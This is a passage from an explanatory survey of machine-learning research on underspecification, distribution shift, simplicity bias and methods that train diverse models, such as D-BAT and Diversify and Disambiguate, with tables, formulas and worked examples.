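The simulated epidemic shows how an arbitrary choice can determine a model's behaviour. The number of infectious people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where S of the N people are still susceptible. Early in the outbreak S/N is close to 1, which is why the early counts fix only β − 1/D.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts both numbers a little to reduce the error. A small increase in D changes the growth rate only 1/D² times as much as an equal increase in β, so plain gradient descent moves D 1/D² times as far. If D starts at 10 days, it stays close to 10 while β changes until the growth rate is right. With a growth rate of 0.25 a day, starting D at 4 and 10 days leads to the two forecasts described earlier, with peaks of 15% and 36%, and starting it at 20 days leads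 to a peak of about 53%.

#### A thousand genetic risk scores

The next case uses real data and a linear model. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so it is hard to tell which of them affect the trait. Researchers usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each.

D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters. The scores had similar errors for British participants, but their errors varied far more for non-British participants. The rank correlation between errors in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choices for British participants and no better for non-British participants.

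#### Image classifiers

For ordinary photographs, the group trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model, 30 times, each time starting from the same version pretrained on another large collection of images. They stress-tested the models on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across runs, in percentage points.

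| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. BiT, a larger model pretrained on more data, was more accurate on every test, but the accuracy of its runs still varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones.

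Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted images, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a modest correlation. The ObjectNet evidence is weaker because accuracy there varied little and, for BiT, had a rank correlation of 0.47 with ordinary accuracy. Models with similar overall accuracy can still fail on different photographs. On average, two ResNet-50 models gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

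#### Medical images

The group trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera. The models varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones on a fifth type than on those four. The test for the fifth type had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but sampling noise would not readily explain the difference in variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

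A similar experiment with ten classifiers of skin conditions is less convincing. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation within four skin types with what chance would produce, and only one type stood out (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would have an 11% chance of producing at least one result that extreme even if skin type made no difference. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

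#### Gender associations in language models

McCoy's group had conjectured that BERT would vary even more if someone also repeated the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. To measure gender associations, they checked how much more similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the score differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

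Across the 100 models, the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. In a second task, which asks whom a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The rank correlation between task performance and gender association was weak in both cases, at 0.21 and 0.08, so a model does not need strong gender associations to do either task well.

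Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations, especially in the pronoun task. Repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained model therefore doesn't reveal all the variation. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained copies differed by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

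#### Kidney injury and the time of day

The last case was a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors order blood tests at different times and in different combinations depending on how closely they are watching a patient. A model can therefore predict injury from the patient's physiology, the staff's routines, or both, and the routines may differ at another hospital.

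The group trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five seeds, on records from a dataset of 703,782 patients. They then shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The models got worse by different amounts. Even when two versions differed only in their seed, these changes to the data mostly altered their decisions for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day predicted equally well on the ordinary test, as one would expect if the problem was underspecification and not structural failure.

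### How much of the variation is noise

A finite test set makes equally good models look different, so some of the variation between seeds is measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated this noise from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller BERT, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated variation in true error was 0.21 points. The best 15% of its seeds on one held-out set were 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger BERT, test error varied by 2.24 points and true error by an estimated 2.08, so almost all of the variation was real.

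These results concern data from the training distribution, where they support the claim that many seeds are equivalent. They also give reason to distrust small differences on small stress tests, such as those between skin types. But noise of this size cannot explain a range of 0 to 66% on the sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that held-out accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on shifted data, although the experiments above might suggest otherwise. They evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one shifted, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after they rescaled both axes with the probit function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

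| Training source | Shifted data | Share of variance the line explains | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A new test set collected in a similar way | 99.7% | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way | 99.6% | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 98.4% | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 88.1% | 66 |
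| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 53.6% | 63 |

For CIFAR-10, models fell on the same line regardless of their size, how long they were trained or how much data they were trained on, and so did older methods such as nearest neighbours. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. An engineer who expects a shift of this kind can therefore choose the model with the highest ordinary test score.

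#### Why both results can be true

Miller and colleagues discuss the work of D'Amour's group and find "no clear contradiction" with their own. They accept the evidence from retinal images and from some image corruptions. They point out that ObjectNet accuracy is broadly predictable, and they question the skin results for the reason given above.

Another difference is that Miller's models range from poor to excellent, whereas D'Amour's all have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. A strong trend across thousands of varied models is compatible with large differences between seeds. Suppose the shifted accuracies of a varied collection have a standard deviation of 15 points, and models typically lie 2.4 points from the trend line, which was the spread of the ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images. The line then explains 1 − (2.4/15)², or 97%, of the variance. But it predicts the same shifted accuracy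 for any two models with the same ordinary accuracy, so it explains none of the difference between them.

The groups' theoretical results fit together too. Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple model with two classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds around the points μ and −μ, in d dimensions. The shift multiplies μ by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and then moves μ a fixed distance in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, with high probability,

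Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82%, and one with 99% drops to about 95%. The line appears because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one a given classifier uses, so the move barely affects its accuracy.

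The proof fails if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues analysed that case for a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Two such networks have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but a small shift aimed at one of them can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Moving cows onto sand is closer to this case, because it changes the property that a background classifier depends on and leaves an animal classifier unaffected.

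The line is thus good evidence about new test sets, later years and, less precisely, new camera sites, but weak evidence about a shift that breaks a particular correlation in the training data. Miller and colleagues found no line for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

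### When better test scores go with worse results

On Camelyon17, higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy at the new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ordinary accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

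The range of ordinary accuracy was narrow, so they trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range and showed more clearly that accuracy at the new hospital rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could have missed such patterns because of the models they sampled. When the team plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for all ten passes, the falling trend disappeared. These models formed a vertical band, with similar ordinary accuracy but varied accuracy at the new hospital, which looks like pure underspecification. Researchers who discard every model with less than the best ordinary accuracy can't discover that some of the discarded models do better on shifted data.

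Teney's group found inverse correlations between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature for telling waterbirds from landbirds. They call the cause misspecification, which corresponds to what D'Amour's group called structural failure. The example with X₁ and X₂ from Arjovsky's group is one instance. Teney's group proved a general version of it for linear models, showing that adding a spurious feature lowers the error on the training distribution and, if the shift is large enough, raises it on the shifted data.

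These experiments show that inverse correlations occur in real datasets, but not how common they are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. In the Camelyon17 experiment they retrained only the last layer, so networks trained from start to finish with the same penalty might behave differently. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the task, since other methods that build in knowledge about the task exceed Teney and colleagues' best results both on the training distribution and at the new hospital.

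### Newer evidence on when the line holds

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under distribution shift in such conditions. Real datasets often contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features, so a negative correlation can arise without an obvious shortcut, such as an image's background.

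*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech recognition model that differed only in their seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the source of the training data, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. With six seeds, that would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of an inverse relationship. All the runs started from the same weights, so the differences came only from the order of the data and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

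Subgroup scores are not necessarily a better guide than average accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined *provenance shift*, in which training data come from several sources and the relationship between source and label later changes. Worst-group accuracy on the training distribution did not strongly correlate with worst-group accuracy after the shift, though the comparison used five seeds, too few to detect any but a very strong correlation. Worst-group accuracy after the shift did closely follow the size of the shift. An engineer may therefore learn more from an estimate of how much the source-label relationship will change than from the original test score.

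More accurate models are not always better at recognising inputs unlike their training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 ImageNet models with a range of methods for detecting such inputs. Among models with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, there was practically no relationship (−0.08).

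### Mistakes that every seed shares

Retraining with new seeds is an easy way to obtain several hypotheses, and their disagreements can show which inputs need a label. The 100 BERT models would be useful for this on conjunctions such as "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge", because some would answer differently if the others answered "entailment". On these sentences, the models were right 45% of the time on average, with individual scores ranging from 12% to 72%.

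On passive sentences, the same models were right only about 1% of the time. HANS has only two possible answers, so two models can disagree only when one of them is right, which limits their disagreement to about 2% of these sentences. Someone who relied on disagreement to detect errors would therefore miss nearly all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the random seed explores only part of the set of near-optimal models, so their results understate how much equally accurate models can differ. If training favours the same easy feature in every run, a hundred more runs may not produce the rule the designer intended.

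## 2020 to 2022: simplicity bias and the first training methods that force models to differ

Networks trained from different random seeds often repeat the same mistakes because they tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers measured how strong this *simplicity bias* can be and developed training methods that penalise models for being alike.

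### Networks that ignore half the image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images in which two features predict the label but one is much easier to learn. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck.

To find out which half a network relied on, they randomised one half so that it no longer predicted the label. With the digits randomised, four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the photographs randomised, all four still scored 1.00. One of the four told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when that was its only task, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

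Randomising the photographs also left the networks' confidence almost unchanged. Confidence is about the same for a 0 above a truck as for a 0 above a car, so an engineer who searches for low-confidence predictions will miss these cross-type examples.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. If one class has negative values and the other positive, the boundary needs one piece, a cut at zero. If one class lies near zero and the other on both sides of it, the boundary needs two cuts. In artificial data with one single-cut feature and 249 more complex ones, all perfectly predictive, networks used only the single-cut feature. Changing the optimiser or the size of the random starting weights made no difference.

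The bias can even reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the single-cut feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while 49 complex features predicted it every time. The networks scored about 95%, but reached about 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. Searching 180 combinations of training settings did not help. The most accurate predictor did not need the simple feature, so this was not structural failure.

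The same group tested when training with new seeds helps. When all the features were equally complex, models trained from different seeds used different features, and averaging ten models improved accuracy by about 20%. When one feature was simpler but noisy, every model used it and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten models left accuracy at 75%. Changing the seed therefore produces models that use different features when those features are about equally easy to learn, but the feature a designer intends is often harder than the spurious one.

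These demonstrations use artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a "feature" in an ordinary photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even without an obvious spurious feature, when one group of examples is more complex for the network than another.

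### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that passes the ordinary held-out test but fails on shifted data. In one example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller.

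Both shortcuts are simple in Shah's sense. A weighted sum of pixels can classify the images by location, with positive weights in the stars' corners and negative weights in the moons'. But how easily a network learns a shortcut also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

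They also point to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, under which a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the digit alone brings p to 0.99, the remaining loss is only 0.01, so learning about cars and trucks can reduce it very little.

### Penalising models that respond to the same features

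Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many models at once and penalised them for responding to the same features. They measured this with the *input gradient*, a list of numbers showing how much a model's score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The similarity of two models g₁ and g₂ at an input h is the dot product of their gradients:

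δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h).

Suppose an input has only two numbers, one for the digit and one for the photograph. A model that scores by the digit has the gradient (1, 0), and a model that scores by the photograph has the gradient (0, 1). Two models that both score by the digit have a similarity of 1, while a model that scores by the digit and one that scores by the photograph have a similarity of 0. The training loss is the sum of all the models' ordinary losses, plus a weight λ times the similarity of every pair of models at every training example.

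The ordinary losses force all the models to give the right answers on the training examples. The penalty, which doesn't require any shifted data, makes their answers change in different ways as the input moves away from those examples. Pushing the models' weights apart would be less useful, because two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function.

#### Collages with four tiles

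For a harder test, Teney's team made collages of four tiles: an MNIST digit, an SVHN house number, a Fashion-MNIST piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 vehicle. In the training data, all four tiles predicted the label. Each of four test sets kept one tile predictive and randomised the other three, so a model scored above 50% only if it used the predictive tile. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection, chosen separately for each test set.

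| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary model trained with only that tile predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

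All 32 ordinary models used only the digit. Training with the penalty produced models for all four tiles, even though the system wasn't given the number of tiles. Each model tended to specialise in one tile. But it took dozens of models to come near the best possible accuracy on clothing and vehicles.

The team had first tried training the models one after another. Each new model differed only slightly from the previous one, for instance by using another pixel of the same digit, and never used a different tile.

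#### Gains on photographs, and how to pick a model

The gains on more realistic images were smaller. One dataset of human activities has, for example, training photographs of people climbing rock and test photographs of people climbing ice. The best of 64 ordinary models scored 64.9% on it, and the best of 64 models trained with the penalty scored 67.1%. Two simpler penalties that do not compare models reached 67.0%, so diversity may not explain the gain. On PACS, which tests whether a model can recognise objects in an unfamiliar visual style, the best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

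These figures assume that someone picks the best model in the collection, which the experimenters did using the test labels. A model picked this way could have scored well by luck, so Teney and colleagues also took the model they had picked on PACS and tested it on a different dataset. Its detection score there was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model.

The training labels don't determine which model to pick, so a designer has to add information, which the method leaves until after training. The information could come from a small labelled set of shifted data or from an expert who inspects what each model relies on. In the collages, a map of a model's input gradients shows which tile it uses, so a person could choose between a model that uses the digit and one that uses the vehicle without labelling anything.

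### Counting models to measure underspecification

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney et al., 2022) addresses the need to train so many models. Gradients can differ in ways that don't matter. If two models each depend on a different pixel of the digit, their gradients have a similarity of zero, yet the models give the same answer on almost any real image. Without a further constraint, training produced many such models before any model used another tile.

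The added constraint keeps each model's gradient close to directions in which real images vary. The team learned these directions from unlabelled images that covered all combinations of the tiles, and penalised the part of each gradient that lay outside them. Four models were then enough to cover the four tiles. With eight models and a final round of training without the penalties, the best accuracies were 99.7% for digits, 90.9% for house numbers, 81.4% for clothing and 67.4% for vehicles, all close to the best possible.

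They also proposed a way to measure how underspecified a task is. Their formal definition takes the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data but give different answers on nearly all shifted inputs, and compares its volume with that of the whole model class. Taken literally, this does not work for the two-label tasks they study, because on any given input at least two of any three models must agree. In their more flexible practical measure, an engineer trains more and more models under the two constraints and counts how many still reach a low loss.

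If the count is above one, the data allow more than one rule, and a designer can learn this before collecting any new labels. But the count may not match the number of meanings a person would recognise. The collages had four intended cues, yet the method worked well with up to 24 models, which split the tiles into ever finer parts. That limit matched an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the images vary. The team left thorough validation of the measure to future work.

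They also applied the method to Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with an unseen hospital. They froze a trained network's features and fitted new classifiers on top. Ordinary classifiers scored 68.4% at the new hospital with almost no variation between seeds, while the best of 12 constrained classifiers averaged 81.6%. The network had therefore extracted useful features that its own classifier did not use.

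Choosing that classifier was still a problem, because the best one at the validation hospital was usually not the best at the test hospital. However, accuracy on a labelled 1% of the test hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on all of them.

In a third experiment, models answered yes-or-no questions about photographs. Three models were asked whether a man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses. All three wrongly answered "yes", but they relied on different parts of the picture. Comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake, although a person comparing the highlighted regions each model relied on might have noticed it.

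### D-BAT: disagreeing on unlabelled data

A more direct approach is to penalise models for giving the same answers on shifted inputs. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) does this with D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training"), which needs unlabelled shifted data. At about the same time, Lee and colleagues developed Diversify and Disambiguate, which makes models statistically independent on such data and then requests labels to choose between them.

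#### A bound on an unknown error

The derivation starts with a model h₁ that fits the training data. Its error on shifted data is unknown because there are no labels. Pagliardini's team assumes that some rule h\* is right on both the training data and the shifted data. If d(h₁, h) is the share of shifted inputs on which h₁ and h give different answers, then

error of h₁ on shifted data = d(h₁, h\*) ≤ the largest d(h₁, h) for any h that fits the training data.

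The equality holds because h\* gives the correct answers on the shifted data. The inequality holds because h\* also fits the training data, so it is one of the rules on the right-hand side. Calculating that side requires no labels from the shifted data.

In the cows and camels example, let h₁ be the background rule, and let the shifted data contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often. Each mixed rule differs from h₁ on 25% of photographs, and the animal rule differs from it on 50%. So the background rule's error is at most 50%, whichever of the four rules the designer meant.

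The bound can fail if no rule is right on both sources. For example, if the new source labels animals correctly except that it calls cows on grass "camel", the background rule is wrong on 75% of photographs. The assumption that some rule is right on both sources also rules out structural failure, such as the blurred photographs on which the animal rule does not fit the training labels well.

#### The loss term

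To approximate the most different rule, Pagliardini and colleagues first train h₁ in the usual way and keep it fixed. They then train a second model, h₂, to fit the labelled data while minimising an agreement penalty on the unlabelled data. If h₁ gives the two labels probabilities p₀ and p₁, and h₂ gives them q₀ and q₁, the penalty for one input is

A = −log(p₀q₁ + p₁q₀).

The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models pick different labels when each samples one from its own probabilities. If both give label 0 a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty is about 1.71. If h₂ instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the penalty falls to about 0.20. If h₁ gives each label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 whatever h₂ predicts, so the penalty only affects h₂ where h₁ favors one label.

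A weight α sets how much the penalty counts. If α is too large, the penalty can push h₂ to give wrong answers where the first model was right. The best values of α ranged from one millionth to 1, depending on the network and the unlabelled data.

Training one model after another works with D-BAT, although it failed for Teney's team. A second model that also relies on the digit but uses different pixels has a different gradient, but it gives the same answers on the unlabelled images, so D-BAT still penalises it. Pagliardini's team preferred to train the models in sequence because training both together was unstable and could lose the simplest rule, which might be the intended one. They also tried the 2021 gradient penalty with only two models on images of stacked digits, and it either reduced accuracy or barely increased the use of the harder digit.

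Colour and shape may both predict a binary label in the training data. If the first model uses colour and the unlabelled data contain only the two mismatched combinations of colour and shape, then in theory D-BAT's second model learns to use shape, because it must contradict the first model on both combinations.

A third model would have less to gain in a two-label task. If the first two predict opposite labels with 0.9 confidence, a third that matches either one gets an average penalty of about 0.96, while one that stays undecided gets 0.69, so training encourages indecision rather than a third rule. The team did train groups of up to five models, but Teney's group doubted that two models would do well on collages with four cues.

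### Results with two models

In the main experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models and reported results for the one with the higher validation accuracy. The unlabelled images in this table come from the same source as the test images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with its own colour in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
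| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in different visual styles) | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% |

In the first three datasets, two features are completely correlated in training, and the test labels follow the harder one. Ordinary training scored close to chance on these datasets, while D-BAT learned much of the harder feature. When its unlabelled images came from a different source, D-BAT still reached 89.0% on clothing but only 58.0% on vehicles.

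The gains were small on Waterbirds and Office-Home. The gain on Camelyon17 was large, but the best penalty weight there was one millionth, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from disagreement.

Validation data supplied the missing information. In the first three datasets, the easy feature was random in the validation images, so their labels showed which model used the harder feature.

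### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

A D-BAT pair can also indicate uncertainty before anyone chooses between the models. If both models give a label a probability of 0.9, their average is 0.9. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5, which indicates uncertainty even though each model is confident.

Pagliardini's team tested this with pairs of models trained to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. They blended a 0 and a 1 in varying proportions, and also made images unlike any real digit by extrapolating the blend beyond either one. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the extrapolated images. Both kinds had about 99% accuracy on real digits.

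In a second test, groups of four models learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then received images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. On these images, ordinary groups often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT groups' probabilities were below 0.7. On the original five classes, the D-BAT groups' accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary groups.

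D-BAT had an advantage in both tests because, unlike the ordinary models, it had trained on unlabelled images of other digits or classes. The tests also measure whether a system recognises unfamiliar images, which is different from recognising an ambiguous task. None of the five CIFAR-10 labels would be right for most of the CIFAR-100 images, so a person could not settle the models' disagreement by choosing a label, as they could for a cow on sand.

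## 2022: Diversify and Disambiguate

Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, first trains several hypotheses that fit the labelled data but make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data. It then uses a few labels, or a person's judgement, to choose one of them. DivDis produces its hypotheses by training, whereas query by committee and the KWIK learners needed a designer to list them.

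### Which differences count

DivDis needs labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples of the inputs it will receive in use. Lee and colleagues assume that both sets are drawn from the same kinds of example in different proportions, which can be zero. For example, cows on sand might make up a quarter of the unlabelled photographs and none of the labelled ones.

A neural network's near-optimal set is far too large to search directly, so Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give the same answer to every unlabelled example. If the unlabelled photographs include cows on sand but no camels on grass, the four rules that fit the cows and camels fall into two groups, according to how they label a cow on sand. Whoever collects the unlabelled photographs therefore determines which differences between rules the system can detect.

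### Training the heads

All the hypotheses share one network, which turns an image into a list of features. Each head is a final layer that makes its own prediction from those features. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. Compute every head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled batch.
3. For every pair of heads, compute the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled batch. This number is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's.
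4. Compare how often each head predicts each label on the unlabelled batch with the frequencies the designer expects.
5. Adjust all the weights to reduce the total

L = Σ cross-entropy + λ₁ · Σ mutual information + λ₂ · Σ frequency penalty.

The designer sets λ₁ and λ₂, and λ₁ was 10 in most of the experiments. The second batch roughly doubles the time and memory of a training step. Extra heads add little to either, whereas D-BAT needs a separate network for each hypothesis.

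### Why the heads should be independent

Let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled examples on which one head answers a and the other answers b, and let p(a) and p(b) be the shares for each head separately. The mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. During training the heads output probabilities, so the shares are averages over the batch.

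Suppose the unlabelled data consist of four photographs, one for each combination of animal and background, and the first head classifies by background. If the second head classifies by animal, each of the four pairs of answers occurs once. Every p(a, b) is then 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If the second head also classifies by background, only two pairs of answers occur, each with probability 1/2, and the mutual information is log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, or 0.693 nats.

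A head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head also produces two pairs, each with a share of 1/2, and scores 0.693. The table adds two more candidates for the second head. Its last column shows the frequency penalty when the designer expects as many cows as camels.

| Second head | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Mutual information | Frequency penalty |
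|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule again | Cow | Camel | Camel | Cow | 0.693 | 0 |
| Exact opposite | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel | 0.693 | 0 |
| Animal rule | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel | 0 | 0 |
| "Camel" only for a camel on sand | Cow | Camel | Cow | Cow | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Always "cow" | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow | 0 | 0.693 |

Lee and colleagues decided against training heads to give opposite answers, because a head and its exact opposite rely on the same feature. The opposite head in the table contradicts the training labels, but a network could avoid contradicting them if the unlabelled photographs looked slightly different, for instance because of a new camera. A head could then follow the background in photographs from the old camera and reverse its answers for the new one. It would disagree with the first head on every unlabelled photograph without having learned anything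 about animals.

A head that answers "cow" to every unlabelled photograph has no mutual information with any other head, since its answer never varies. The frequency penalty discourages this by comparing the head's label frequencies p with the expected frequencies q. The penalty is Σ p(a) · log[p(a)/q(a)], which comes to 0.693 for a head that always gives the same answer.

Together, the two terms also discourage the heads from adopting the two mixed rules. Heads that did so would disagree about both cross-type photographs, but they would still have a mutual information of 0.085, and each would have a frequency penalty of 0.131. Among the four rules that fit the training data, only the animal rule and the background rule form a pair with no penalty from either term. An undecided head, which follows the labels on the familiar photographs but gives each label a probability of 0.5 on the cross-type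 ones, is also penalized, because it has a mutual information of 0.131 with the background head.

This arithmetic depends on the mix of unlabelled photographs. If they were all cross-type examples, the animal rule and the background rule would always give opposite answers, so DivDis's penalty would be highest for the pair the designer needs, while D-BAT's would be lowest. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues later confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) that DivDis works best when the two features agree on half of the unlabelled data.

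### Heads that start alike and separate

Lee and colleagues observed the heads separating in a simple task with points on a plane. In the training data, all points in the upper left belonged to one class and all those in the lower right to the other. A vertical boundary, a horizontal one and a range of diagonals all fit this data. The unlabelled points covered all four quadrants.

For about the first 100 steps, two heads learned nearly the same boundary, and their mutual information rose as their training loss fell. They then moved apart until one used the horizontal position and the other the vertical position. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as a repulsive force between functions. It leaves two heads about as far apart as the training data allow, which is useful if the intended rule is at one extreme, but they will miss a diagonal rule that combines both coordinates. A run with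 20 heads covered the whole range, including the diagonal.

In another version, the researchers added noise to the horizontal position, so the correct vertical boundary made some mistakes even on the training data. One of the two heads still learned that boundary, whereas an ordinary network would have favoured the easier one.

### Three ways to choose a head

The way to choose a head that needs the fewest labels is to label the examples on which the heads disagree most. DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, a person labels the top few, and the system keeps the head with the most correct answers. In most of the experiments, the person labelled 16 examples. The examples are real photographs, such as a cow on sand, so the person doesn't have to label the meaningless grey patterns that worried alignment researchers in the tank story.

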